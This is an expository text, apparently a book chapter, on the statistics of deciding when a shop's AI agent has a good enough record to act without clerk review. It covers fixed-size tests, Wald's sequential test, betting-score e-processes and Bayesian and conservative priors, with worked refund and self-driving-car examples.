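The shop can choose a test by both kinds of error. Suppose it believes that a well-built refund agent fails about 0.2% of the time and wants such an agent to pass at least nine times in ten. The test that allows two failures would pass it only 87% of the time, so the shop chooses 773 trials with up to three failures. That takes just under four days of small refunds, compared with a day and a half for the clean-record test. Since the shop waits 30 days for late complaints before it records any trial, the longer test lengthens the total wait for a decision by less than a tenth. A wrong $50 refund during the test costs little, and as long as clerks review every proposal, most wrong refunds never go out.

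For account deletions, however, allowing one failure would lengthen the test from 299 days to 473, and the shop may well decide that a single proposal to delete the wrong customer's account is reason enough to keep the reviewer. A clean-record test is the shortest test for a given tolerated rate and confidence level. It suits actions with few trials available, or systems whose failure rate is likely to be far below the limit.

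The cost of a trial also matters, because a developer who tests an agent before release has to pay for every run, while the shop's trials come from ordinary work. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a report on a tool for testing AI agents, puts one complex run with a leading model at $5 to $15. At those prices, 299 runs cost roughly $1,500 to $4,500, and moving to the 628-trial test adds at least $1,600. Simple runs are far cheaper. Bhardwaj's evaluation comprised 7,605 trials and cost $227, or about three cents per trial. At that price, a developer has little reason to insist on a perfect record.

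Allowing some failures also reduces the temptation to reclassify them. If one failure ends the test, the result can depend on a single disputed refund, and a manager who wants the promotion has a strong motive to call it a no-test event. With three failures allowed, one doubtful case rarely decides the outcome. The shop should still find the cause of each failure it allows, because three unrelated slips are easier to accept than three skipped identity checks, even though they count the same in the calculation.

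### Pass, fail and inconclusive

Failing the test does not necessarily show that an agent is bad. One failure in 299 trials is consistent with a failure rate of 0.1% and with one of 1.5%. A pass/fail test would give this agent the same result as one that had failed thirty times.

Bhardwaj's AgentAssay runs an agent repeatedly on the same task and calculates a 95% confidence interval for its success rate. The agent passes if the interval's lower limit is at or above the required success rate, and fails if the upper limit is below it. Otherwise, the verdict is "inconclusive".

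In Bhardwaj's example, an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time. It succeeds in 45 of 50 trials, or 90%, but the interval for its true success rate runs from 78.9% to 95.8%. The result is inconclusive because that range includes rates both above and below 85%. If the agent also succeeds in 90% of 100 trials, the lower limit rises to 82.6%, which is still too low. With the same success rate over 200 trials, the lower limit reaches 85.3% and the agent passes.

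These limits come from the Wilson interval, which is an approximation, and the printed figures are slightly off. The formula gives 0.786 for 50 trials and 0.851 for 200. The corrected figures don't change the verdicts, but the 200-trial result only narrowly meets the requirement. The exact method, a Clopper-Pearson interval, gives a lower limit of 0.8498 for 180 successes in 200 trials. That is just below the requirement, so the verdict would still be "inconclusive". A team should therefore specify both its method and its threshold before the test.

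The shop can add a third verdict, inconclusive, to its own tests. In the 628-trial test, an agent passes with at most two failures. The shop can fail an agent with 12 or more, because an agent at the 1% limit would fail that often in fewer than 3% of tests. Anything from three to 11 failures is inconclusive, and many decent agents will land in this range. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5% passes 39% of the time and is inconclusive nearly all the rest of the time.

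If the agent fails, the shop should repair or replace it, but if the result is inconclusive, more evidence may settle the matter. AgentAssay refers inconclusive results to a person, who may release the software anyway. For a promotion this would be a loophole, since a manager could grant the permission on evidence too weak for the agent to pass the test. A safer default is for clerks to keep reviewing every proposal. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also let an evaluator return "unresolved", and require only that it rarely certifies an unsafe system.

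Adding trials after an inconclusive result raises the risk of a false promotion. Suppose the shop plans a clean-record test of 299 trials, finds one failure, and continues to 473 trials because a test of that length allows one failure. Each test alone has a false-promotion risk of just under 5%, but with two chances to pass, an agent at the 1% limit will be promoted 7.6% of the time. GS and colleagues recommend something similar when they suggest adding runs only while a pass still looks feasible. If an evaluator moved from their 45-run test to their 77-run test in this way, the risk would rise from 10% to 14.5%. A shop that wants to extend its record, or to check it every day, needs a test designed for repeated checking.

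## Testing a record that is checked as it grows

The shop's dashboard shows the agent's record every morning, and the head of customer service wants to promote the agent on the first morning that the figures look good enough. Statisticians call this optional stopping, because the results determine when the counting ends. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes it as ordinary practice for teams with deployed agents, who follow a reliability figure and release the agent once it seems high enough. A fixed-size test doesn't allow this, because its 5% risk of false promotion holds only if the shop checks the record once.

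### Why repeated checks raise the risk

An agent that fails exactly 1% of the time is the borderline case. As calculated earlier, its chance of promotion rises to 7.6% if the shop extends a failed 299-trial test to 473 trials. A third check, at 628 trials with two failures allowed, raises that chance to 9.3%.

| Check | Failures allowed | Chance of promotion at this check | Chance of promotion so far |
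|---|---|---|---|
| 299 trials | 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 473 trials | 1 | 2.6% | 7.6% |
| 628 trials | 2 | 1.8% | 9.3% |

To pass at the second check, the agent must fail exactly once in the first 299 trials and never in the next 174. The chance of that is 299 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴⁷², or 2.6%. To pass at the third, it must fail exactly twice in the first 473 trials, with at least one of those failures in the first 299, and never in the next 155.

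Three checks carry the same risk as a check after every refund. The 95% upper bound first falls to 1% at 299 trials for a record with no failures, at 473 for a record with one and at 628 for a record with two. A manager who recalculates the bound after each refund, and promotes the agent as soon as the bound reaches 1%, is therefore following the rule in the table. A fourth chance, at 773 trials with three failures, raises the risk to 10.7%. With no limit on the number of trials, the borderline agent is certain to pass eventually, because the test continues until the agent has a lucky enough stretch.

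*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in simulated comparisons of robot control programs. Applying a standard fixed-size test after every trial pushed its error rate above its 5% limit.

One remedy is to divide the 5% among the checks, as the shop would among its three action classes. With three checks, the first again needs 408 clean trials. This works, but the shop has to decide beforehand how many times it will check.

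The Bayesian stopping rule principle is correct, but it does not limit how often a borderline agent passes. It holds that a posterior depends on the prior and the results, so the reason for stopping cannot change it. Some statisticians therefore deny that stopping early is a problem, and *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a paper on Bayesian tests of language models, appeals to the principle. Suppose the shop starts from the uniform prior and stops once the probability of a failure rate below 1% reaches 95%. It would promote at 298, 472 or 627 trials, nearly the same rule as before, and an agent at exactly 1% would still pass more than 9% of the time. The 95% is the probability that a promoted agent's failure rate is below 1%, and it is right only if the prior matches the agents the shop tests.

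### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

In 1945, Abraham Wald published the sequential probability ratio test, which is designed for continuous checking. It compares two specific hypotheses about the failure rate. The shop might choose 0.1% for a good agent and 1% for a bad one. After each trial, the shop divides the probability of the record if the agent is good by its probability if the agent is bad, and keeps the logarithm of that ratio as a running score.

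The score starts at zero. For a good rate *g* and a bad rate *b*, the steps are:

- after a clean trial, add ln[(1 − *g*) ÷ (1 − *b*)] = ln(0.999 ÷ 0.99) = 0.00905
- after a failure, add ln(*g* ÷ *b*) = ln(0.001 ÷ 0.01) = −2.303

A clean trial adds little to the evidence that an agent is good, because a good agent is only slightly more likely than a bad one to produce it. A failure reduces that evidence much more, because it is ten times as likely from a bad agent.

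The shop keeps counting until the score reaches one of two boundaries. It promotes the agent when the score reaches ln[(1 − *β*) ÷ *α*] and refuses when it falls to ln[*β* ÷ (1 − *α*)], where *α* is the accepted chance of promoting the bad agent and *β* is the accepted chance of refusing the good one. With both chances set at 5%, the boundaries are ln 19 = 2.944 and −2.944.

An agent with no failures needs 326 trials to be promoted (2.944 ÷ 0.00905 = 325.4, rounded up). Each failure adds about 254 clean trials to that requirement (2.303 ÷ 0.00905). A single failure therefore never ends the test, but two failures do if fewer than 184 clean trials came before the second.

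Wald's boundaries are approximate because the score usually jumps past them. In this example, the true chance of promoting the 1% agent is about 5.1%, and the chance of refusing the 0.1% agent is only about 2%.

### When the true rate lies between the two hypotheses

The two error limits apply at failure rates of 0.1% and 1%, but the agent's real rate may well be in between. The score's upward and downward steps balance on average at a failure rate of 0.39%. The score tends to rise below that rate and fall above it. Near 0.39% it has no strong drift in either direction, so the test takes longest and the two outcomes are about equally likely.

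The table compares Wald's test with the 628-trial test that allows two failures.

| True failure rate | Promoted by Wald's test | Average trials in Wald's test | Promoted by the 628-trial test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 415 | 97% |
| 0.2% | 89% | 495 | 87% |
| 0.39% | 56% | 530 | 55% |
| 0.5% | 38% | 485 | 39% |
| 1% | 5% | 250 | 5% |

The two tests make almost the same decisions, but Wald's needs about a third fewer trials on average for a good agent. An unlucky run of Wald's test can still last well beyond 628 trials. The shop could also stop the fixed test at the third failure, but that saves time only on agents that would have failed anyway.

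Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same two error limits needs fewer trials on average when the true failure rate equals either of the two hypothesized rates. The proof does not cover the rates between them. In that range, Wald's test can also refuse an agent that meets the shop's 1% limit. It refuses an agent with a failure rate of 0.5% more often than not. The shop should take this into account when it chooses the good rate, because agents with much higher failure rates than that are unlikely to pass.

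### A score that the shop can check at any time

A small change to Wald's test strictly limits false promotions and removes the need to refuse any agent. The shop uses the same steps without the logarithms. The score starts at 1. The shop multiplies it by 0.999/0.99 (about 1.0091) after each clean trial and by 0.1 after each failure, and promotes the agent when the score reaches 20.

If the true failure rate is 1%, the next trial is clean with probability 0.99, so the average multiplier is

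0.99 × (0.999 ÷ 0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.999 + 0.001 = 1

The score therefore stays level on average. At a failure rate of 2%, the average multiplier is 0.991, and it falls further as the rate rises, so no unacceptable agent's score grows on average.

*PACE* (2026), which describes a test for deciding whether an agent may adopt changes to itself, explains this kind of score as a betting game. In the shop's version, a gambler starts with $1 and bets 90% of their money on each trial being clean. The odds are fair if 1% of trials fail, so a win pays one ninety-ninth of the stake and increases the gambler's money by 0.91%. A loss cuts it to a tenth. If the gambler's money grows large, that is good evidence that failures are rarer than 1%.

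The gambler also shows why 20 is the right threshold. Suppose the gambler plans to stop on reaching $20. If the chance of getting there were more than one in 20, the gambler would finish with more than $1 on average, which is impossible in a game that is fair or worse. This is Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. If a score starts at 1, never goes below zero and cannot grow on average, then

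P(the score ever reaches 1/*α*) ≤ *α*

With *α* = 0.05, the threshold is 20. The shop can check the score daily because the 5% covers every moment at which it might look. Statisticians call such a score an e-process. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) gives the general definition: if the hypothesis under test is true, the average score at the time someone stops is at most 1, whatever rule they use to stop. The shop's hypothesis is that the agent fails at least 1% of the time.

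The number of clean trials needed for promotion follows from the threshold:

(0.999 ÷ 0.99)ⁿ ≥ 20, so *n* ≥ ln 20 ÷ ln(0.999 ÷ 0.99) = 331.03

The shop needs 332 clean trials, 33 more than in the fixed-size test, but a failure no longer ends the test. An agent at the 1% limit has a 3.6% chance of 332 clean trials in a row. The test allows such an agent at most a 5% chance of passing, and the rest of that covers records that contain failures. The extra trials take about four hours for small refunds if these arrive around the clock. They take just over three days for large refunds and about a month for account deletions.

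Suppose the agent's first failure is its 250th refund. At 200 refunds a day, its score is 6.1 at the end of the first day and 9.5 just before the failure, which cuts it to 0.95. The score is back up to 3.7 by the end of the second day and reaches 20 on the third, at refund 587. A fixed test planned for one failure would have taken 473 refunds. With two failures, the score reaches 20 at refund 842, while a fixed test planned for two would have taken 628. In exchange for the longer test, the shop doesn't have to decide in advance how many failures to allow.

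This version has no lower boundary, so an agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% will always pass eventually, after about 445 trials on average. The shop may still give up on an agent at any time. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (2026), which tests add-on skills for agents before a registry accepts them, proves that such a rule for dropping hopeless candidates cannot raise the chance of a false acceptance, though it can cause false refusals. The shop could sensibly stop at a score of 0.05, since the agent would then need another 663 clean trials to pass.

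### Choosing the size of the bet

The shop chose its multipliers for an agent that fails 0.1% of the time. Other choices are just as valid, as long as the average multiplier at a 1% failure rate is 1 and the shop fixes each bet before it sees the next result. The table shows four such choices.

| Rate the bet is designed for | Multiplier after a clean trial | Multiplier after a failure | Trials to promote with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
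|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0101 | 0 | 299 | never | never |
| 0.1% | 1.0091 | 0.1 | 332 | 587 | 842 |
| 0.3% | 1.0071 | 0.3 | 426 | 598 | 769 |
| 0.5% | 1.0051 | 0.5 | 595 | 734 | 872 |

The first row is the familiar clean-record test. A gambler who stakes everything on each trial reaches $20 after 299 wins but goes broke at the first loss. This may be the right bet for account deletions, where the shop would keep the reviewer after a single failure anyway, so holding money back gains nothing.

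The bet designed for 0.3% takes longer to pass an agent with a clean record, but its score recovers faster from failures. It also suits a wider range of agents, because its score tends to grow at any true failure rate below 0.58%, compared with 0.39% for the bolder bet. *Many Steps into One* (2026) proves that an agent whose true failure rate is at or below a bet's balance point is certain to pass eventually if the test has no lower boundary.

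A shop that cannot decide between two bets can split the gambler's dollar between them and add up the results. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that such a mixture keeps the guarantee. With half a dollar on the 0.1% bet and half on the 0.3% bet, the total reaches $20 after 365 clean trials, 33 more than with the better bet alone.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also checked the error limit by simulation. They created 8,000 streams of 500 trials from a system exactly at their limit, an 80% success rate, and tried six bet sizes. With the worst of the six, 4.71% of the streams reached a score of 20 at some point. They also report average times to certification, ranging from 14.6 to 403.9 trials, as a measure of how much a badly chosen bet delays certification. But those times come from the same borderline streams, so they show when the false certificates occurred, not how quickly a good system would pass.

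### Bounds that hold at every check

The shop may also want to know each morning how high the failure rate could still be. The ordinary 95% upper bound is unsuitable for this because it is designed for a single look at the data. A confidence sequence gives a bound after each trial, with 95% confidence that all the bounds are correct.

The shop can keep a running upper bound on the failure rate by computing the betting score against every possible rate, with each bet designed for a true rate one tenth of the rate being tested. A rate is ruled out once its score reaches 20, and the lowest rate ruled out is the current upper bound. After 100 clean trials the bound is 3.3%, compared with 3.0% if the record is checked only once. After 299 it is 1.11%, compared with 1.00%. The bound reaches 1% at 332 clean trials, when the score against 1% reaches 20.

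*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, recommends that researchers who stop a test early report a confidence sequence instead of the fixed-sample interval. The same advice applies to a promotion report. If the shop promotes the agent at refund 587 and then quotes the fixed-sample upper bound, it makes the record look stronger than it is.

### What the guarantee requires

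Bhardwaj and colleagues explain that the score requires that a bad agent's chance of failing on the next trial, given everything that has happened so far, is never below the limit. The trials need not be independent, but an average at the limit is not enough. Suppose the agent fails on 0.1% of refunds for 40 weeks of the year and on 5% during the 12 weeks around Christmas. Its average over the 52 weeks is 1.2%, which is too high. A test that starts in spring will still almost certainly promote it, because the failure rate is low then and the score doesn't measure how the agent will perform in December.

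The limit must also be a fixed number. A shop might instead require the agent to be no worse than its clerks, and estimate the clerks' failure rate from a small sample. *Many Steps into One* examines this mistake in agents that replace repeated reasoning with a stored shortcut once the shortcut seems reliable enough. When the standard was estimated from at most 20 results, the test wrongly accepted shortcuts slightly below that standard 10% to 40% of the time.

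The 5% limits the chance that a bad agent passes, not the chance that a promoted agent is bad. If the shop tested 100 agents and all of them were bad, it would promote about five at most, and every promoted agent would be bad. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) uses a betting score to compare robots, and its main theorem is printed as if it limited the second chance, but the method limits the first.

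Once the score reaches 20, later failures cannot undo the crossing, because Ville's inequality limits the chance that the score ever does so. Bhardwaj and colleagues took one simulated system past the threshold at trial 14, then gave it 340 failures in a row, and their software correctly kept the certificate in force. But a permission should not survive such failures, so the shop needs a separate rule for taking it back. The guarantee covers only one unbroken score, not a counter that restarts at zero after each failure.

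### Savings in tests of robots

Robot researchers have adopted sequential tests because each of their trials takes a person's time. They usually compare two policies, the programs that turn camera images and joint positions into movements. The survey *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) cites a sequential test called STEP, which Snyder and colleagues (2025) found needs up to 32% fewer trials than other sequential tests. In a simulated comparison on three tasks, STEP needed 392 trials of each policy, while two earlier sequential tests needed 554 and 578. A fixed-size test would have used the full 1,500 planned, so STEP needed 74% fewer.

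STEP achieves this by capping the number of trials. The researcher sets the maximum, STEP spreads the 5% risk evenly over those trials, and a computer works out in advance which results justify stopping at each point. An e-process has no maximum, so it reserves some of its risk for trials that may never happen, which makes it slower when the two policies are close. A shop that could never collect more than a few hundred account deletions would have reason to prefer a test with a maximum.

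The number of trials saved depends heavily on how much the success rates differ. On a towel-folding task, one policy succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and the other in 92%, and the sequential tests needed only 17 to 23 trials of each to tell them apart. On a spill-cleaning task with a larger gap, they needed 7 to 14. But when a robot placed a carrot on a plate 59% of the time in one setting and 68% in another, 100 trials in each setting were not enough for any of the tests to detect the difference. Snyder and colleagues estimate that detecting such a gap would require raising the maximum to 500.

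*Beyond Binary Success* extends the approach to partial credit, such as the share of subtasks that a robot completes. With pass-or-fail scores, sequential tests used 25% to 35% fewer trials than the fixed plan in simulation and 16% to 25% fewer on real robots. With partial credit, the reductions were about 70% in simulation and 45% on real robots. On one fruit-sorting task, the number of trials per policy fell from 77 to 18. The shop could also grade refunds, for example by how far the amount was wrong, but it would then be testing the average grade, and a good average would not show that fewer than 1% of refunds are wrong.

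A researcher ranking several policies has to divide the error limit among many comparisons. When a comparison is decided, *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) passes its share of the limit to those still open, and it concentrates new trials where they are expected to settle the most. The method needed up to 50% fewer trials on real robots than earlier rigorous methods. The shop can pass on shares in the same way among its three action classes. If it wants at most a 5% chance of any false promotion among them, and tolerates errors in 1% of the actions in each, every class starts with a threshold of 60. Once one class passes, the threshold for the other two falls to 40, and the last class needs only 20. For a clean record of large refunds, the drop from 60 to 40 cuts the requirement from 453 trials to 408, which saves four or five days.

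### Savings in tests of AI agents

The evidence for AI agents is weaker. Bhardwaj's AgentAssay uses Wald's test to detect whether an agent's success rate has dropped after an update. In the experiments, it needed 22 trials where the fixed-size test used 100. However, every run of every agent passed, so the score moved straight to the boundary each time. The experiments therefore show how soon a perfect record ends the test, but not how well the test detects an agent that has become worse. The settings also allowed a 10% chance of passing such an agent, twice the risk that the shop accepts.

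A worked example in the same report gives a more typical saving. In that example, a fixed-size test for a drop in the success rate from 90% to 80% needs 109 trials. The report lists averages of 52 trials for a healthy agent and 34 for one that has declined when the record is checked as it grows, but its own formulas give about 54 in both cases, which is half as many as the fixed-size test.

Sequential testing can also fail to save any samples. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) repeatedly asks an agent the same question to establish which answer it gives most often. The paper derives a stopping rule that is valid at every check, but shows that it never stops within the budget of 20 samples. At 95% confidence, the most common answer would have to lead the next one by about 150 percentage points after 20 samples,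 and a lead cannot exceed 100. The paper's experiments use a looser rule that does not correct for repeated checks, so the certified guarantee does not cover their sample savings.

Outside agent testing, companies already routinely use tests based on such scores to monitor experiments while they run and to decide whether to release software, according to *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (2026).

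## Combining the trials with what was known beforehand

The tests described so far use only the agent's own trials. An agent must complete 299 clean refunds whether its developer has tested it on thousands of simulated complaints or nobody has tested it at all. Bayesian methods can account for such background through the prior, which the trials then update.

### Updating a failure rate

The most common prior for a failure rate is the Beta distribution. It has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and gives each failure rate *p* a weight proportional to *p*ᵃ⁻¹(1 − *p*)ᵇ⁻¹. If *n* trials contain *r* failures, the probability of that record is proportional to *p*ʳ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʳ. Multiplying the two adds the exponents, so the posterior is another Beta distribution:

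prior Beta(*a*, *b*) → posterior Beta(*a* + *r*, *b* + *n* − *r*)

Each failure adds one to *a* and each clean trial adds one to *b*. The average failure rate under the distribution is *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*), and the sum *a* + *b* acts like a number of trials already seen. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), which compares people's changing beliefs about an AI's accuracy with Bayesian updating, describes each person's starting belief by its average and its effective sample size, *a* + *b*.

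Suppose the shop starts from Beta(1, 99), which has an average of 1% and counts as much as 100 trials. After 100 clean refunds, the posterior is Beta(1, 199) and the average has halved to 0.5%.

To decide on a promotion, the shop needs the probability that the failure rate is below the tolerated 1%. When *a* = 1 and all *n* trials are clean, this probability is 1 − 0.99ᵇ⁺ⁿ. It reaches 95% when *b* + *n* is at least 298.07, the same number that determined the length of the clean-record test. Each unit added to *b* in the prior therefore replaces one real trial.

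| Prior | Average failure rate | Chance of a rate below 1%, before any trials | Clean trials needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 1% | 298 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 6% | 191 |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 63% | 200 |
| Sceptical, Beta(2, 8) | 20% | 0.3% | 464 |

Statisticians often use the uniform or Jeffreys prior when they have no particular information, but the uniform prior requires 107 more clean trials. The Jeffreys prior concentrates its weight near failure rates of 0% and 100%. Clean trials quickly rule out the high rates, and much of the remaining weight is close to zero. Beta(1, 99) looks far more optimistic than Jeffreys but requires nine more trials, because it gives a lot of weight to rates just above 1%, which clean trials are slow to rule out.

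The sceptical prior is the uniform prior plus eight imaginary trials, one of which failed. It therefore requires 464 clean trials, eight fewer than the 472 trials that the uniform prior requires when one of them fails.

The choice of prior matters less as failures accumulate. After 100 clean trials, the average failure rate ranges from 0.5% to 1.8% across the four priors. After 2,000 trials with ten failures, it ranges only from 0.52% to 0.60%. But an agent being considered for promotion usually has few failures or none, which is when the prior matters most.

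### Why the average is not enough

Some designs for AI agents use Beta distributions to adjust permissions automatically. *SAFEFLOW* (2025), a protocol for controlling what agents may read and do, treats each operation as a trial, weights operations on riskier information differently, and compares the posterior mean with a threshold.

The posterior average can reach the threshold long before the evidence is strong. If the shop starts from a uniform prior and sees 98 clean refunds, its posterior is Beta(1, 99). The average failure rate is then 1%, but there is a 37% chance that the true rate is higher. A rule based on the average would promote the agent 200 trials earlier than a rule that requires a 95% probability that the true rate is below 1%.

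*Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) makes its score more conservative by gradually reducing the weight of old results and counting each failure more than once. If failures count three times, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time settles at a score of 0.75. The extra weight on failures makes trust fall faster than it rises, but the score no longer estimates the success rate, so the shop could not compare it with a tolerated failure rate.

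### What can justify a prior

Offline tests are the most obvious source of prior evidence. Suppose the agent handled 490 simulated refunds without a failure before the shop installed it. If the shop counted these as real trials, they would exceed the 298 it needs, and it would promote an agent that had never dealt with a customer. It could instead count each simulated refund as a fifth of a real one. That adds 98 clean trials to a uniform prior, giving Beta(1, 99), and the agent then needs 200 clean refunds in the shop.

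The one-fifth weight is a judgement, and it deals with only part of the problem. If the simulation leaves out the hardest complaints, its results are too favourable whatever weight they get. Developers may also have repaired the agent until it passed those particular tests. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) argues that average success on a test gives no information about how an agent handles a slightly rephrased instruction or a change in the systems around it. Deployed agents meet such changes all the time, because companies move databases and revise the documents the agents rely on.

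An earlier version of the agent is a closer match than a simulation, but an update can make an agent worse.

The shop might also look at other agents from the same developer. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) models this argument for safety software. It treats each product's failure rate as a random draw from a distribution that describes the development process, so the records of earlier products provide evidence about the next one. In one example, an assessor has a 5% doubt that the process produces fault-free systems at least 90% of the time. Ten earlier systems with 10,000 clean tests each reduce this doubt to 2.1%. Fifty such systems reduce it to 0.05%, but running a hundred times as many tests on the original ten leaves it at 2.1%. In the example a faulty system fails once in a thousand tests, so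 10,000 clean tests already settle whether a given system is faulty, and the remaining doubt is about how often the process produces faulty ones.

Results from a supplier's other customers give a shop limited evidence. Ten refund agents built on the same language model may all misread the same kind of complaint, so they are closer to one system than to ten. The supplier also chooses which customers to mention.

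Design evidence concerns how the system works. If the payment software blocks a second refund on the same order, duplicates should be very rare whatever the language model proposes. The shop can therefore defend a strong prior about duplicates, but not about refunds that the policy excludes, because recognising those takes more judgement than a simple check can provide. Research on self-driving cars similarly uses simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can verify them by conventional methods even when they cannot verify the machine-learning parts.

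Someone still has to turn this evidence into a probability. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) recommends established methods for eliciting expert judgement. For example, an interviewer describes successes and failures and asks how much each would surprise the expert. Such methods make a judgement easier to examine and less prone to bias, but no true prior exists for them to recover. If experts can defend noticeably different values, the paper recommends repeating the calculation with each.

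### Borrowing from other action classes

A hierarchical model shares evidence between groups of actions. It assumes the groups' failure rates come from a common distribution, estimates that distribution from all the records, and uses it as the prior for each group. The estimated failure rates for groups with few trials then move towards the overall average.

A shared prior can work well within an action class. Suppose the shop has made 1,000 small refunds, 50 for each of 20 types of complaint, with three failures in total. Two of the failures were in refunds for late deliveries. That is a failure rate of 4% for that type, but two failures may just be bad luck. With a shared prior that averages 0.3% and has the weight of 100 trials, the estimate becomes (0.3 + 2) ÷ (100 + 50), or about 1.5%. But if the agent misunderstands the policy on late deliveries and its true failure rate there is close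 to 4%, this estimate is less than half the true rate.

Sharing a prior is much more dangerous between unlike classes. Suppose the shop uses its records for small and large refunds to set a shared prior of Beta(1, 399), with an average failure rate of 0.25%. Applied to account deletions, this prior gives a 98% chance that the agent gets fewer than 1% of deletions wrong, so the agent would qualify to delete accounts alone before it had proposed any deletions.

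The model allows this because it assumes that, before seeing any records, the shop has no reason to expect one class to fail more than another. But the shop does have reasons, because recognising the right account has little to do with applying a refund policy. Two or three classes are also too few to show how much failure rates generally differ between classes, so the strength of the borrowing depends mainly on the modeller's assumptions.

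Mixing a sceptical prior with an optimistic one only partly offsets the optimism. If the shop gives half its prior weight to the optimistic Beta(1, 399) and half to the sceptical uniform prior, the agent reaches 95% after 22 clean deletions, compared with 298 under the uniform prior alone. Those 22 clean deletions are over twenty times as probable under Beta(1, 399) as under the uniform prior, so the uniform prior soon loses nearly all its weight.

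Drug regulators have to decide when such borrowing is acceptable. The FDA's draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), covers borrowing from earlier trials and between groups of patients within a trial. The FDA considers Bayesian methods especially valuable for rare diseases and for children, because there are few patients to study. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, companies must justify how they include the earlier data and show that it will not bias the result. The shop should meet the same requirements when it borrows for deletions, where it has the most to gain because, as with a rare disease, trials are scarce.

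### Looking for the least favourable prior

Any Beta prior assumes far more than the shop knows. A manager may have good reason to be 90% confident that the agent fails less than once in a thousand refunds, but little reason to choose one exact probability curve for the failure rate. When the record contains few or no failures, the arbitrary parts of that curve can determine the result.

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that they can defend. Infinitely many priors are consistent with those beliefs. The assessor finds the prior that leads to the least favourable conclusion after the trials and reports that conclusion.

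The idea grew out of a dispute over nuclear safety. In the early 1990s, British experts could not agree that the software meant to shut down the Sizewell B reactor would fail at most once in 10,000 demands. After a review showed that one in 1,000 would be enough for the plant as a whole, the regulators accepted the weaker claim. Part of the reasoning was that people who were fairly confident of one in 10,000 could safely treat one in 1,000 as true. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), examined whether this kind of argument can ever be valid.

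An expert might be 99% confident that a system's failure rate is at most 0.05% and say nothing more. In the worst case, the rate is exactly 0.05% with probability 99%, and the system always fails with probability 1%. The average failure rate is then about 1.05%, almost all of it from the expert's 1% doubt. To bring this worst-case average down to 0.1% by claiming a rate of at most 0.01%, the expert would need to be 99.91% confident in that claim.

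Clean trials improve the result quickly because they rule out the worst possibilities. After 50 clean demands, the worst-case average falls to 0.0573%, but it can never fall below 0.05% because the expert stated no belief about lower rates. An expert who thinks the system may contain no faults can get past this limit. That belief might be reasonable for a very simple program that engineers have verified as correct, but it is hard to defend for an agent that interprets customers' complaints.

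### 275 million miles or 69 million

Self-driving cars provide the best-known example of the method. In 2013, US drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. The RAND Corporation calculated that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, at 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe. This is the rule of three again, since 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 is about 275 million. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, compared this figure with Bayesian results and found that a uniform prior reduces it by only one mile.

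They then supposed that the developers had aimed for a car 100 times safer than human drivers, and that an assessor was 90% confident before the road test that the car met this goal. Under conservative Bayesian inference, 69 million miles without a fatality would then be enough.

The least favourable prior again has only two points. It places 90% of the probability on a car that is exactly 100 times safer than required, the worst rate consistent with the assessor's belief. The other 10% goes to a car that is just barely too dangerous, because among unsafe cars this one is the most likely to produce a clean record. If *θ* is the prior confidence, *g* the developers' goal and *p* the highest acceptable rate, the probability that the car is safe enough after *n* clean miles is at least

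*θ*(1 − *g*)ⁿ ÷ [*θ*(1 − *g*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

The saving is easier to see as odds. Prior confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that the car is good, and the assessor needs 95%, or 19 to 1, so the road test only has to raise the odds by a factor of 2.1. An assessor who starts at 50% has odds of 1 to 1 and needs the test to raise them by a factor of 19.

The shop can use the same formula for small refunds, with a goal of 0.1% and a tolerated rate of 1%.

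| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Fatality-free miles needed | Clean small refunds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 569 |
| 50% | 273 million | 326 |
| 80% | 144 million | 173 |
| 90% | 69 million | 83 |
| 95% | none | none |
| Classical calculation, no prior | 275 million | 299 |

The method can therefore require either more or less evidence than the classical calculation. An agent with a clean record also needs the second row's 326 refunds in Wald's test with 5% error limits, because both calculations compare the same two failure rates and require the same odds.

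The assessor cannot claim that the system is better than the goal, no matter how long its clean record is. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a strength, because nothing in the stated belief supports a better rate.

A failure makes the conservative method much stricter. After one fatality, supporting a fatality rate of about 0.41 per 100 million miles takes 1.15 billion miles under a uniform prior but 3.88 billion under the conservative method with 90% prior confidence. Once a fatality has occurred, the least favourable prior is one under which a good car almost never has a fatal accident, so even one is strong evidence that the car is not good. The strength of that evidence depends on the lowest failure rate that the assessor considers possible.

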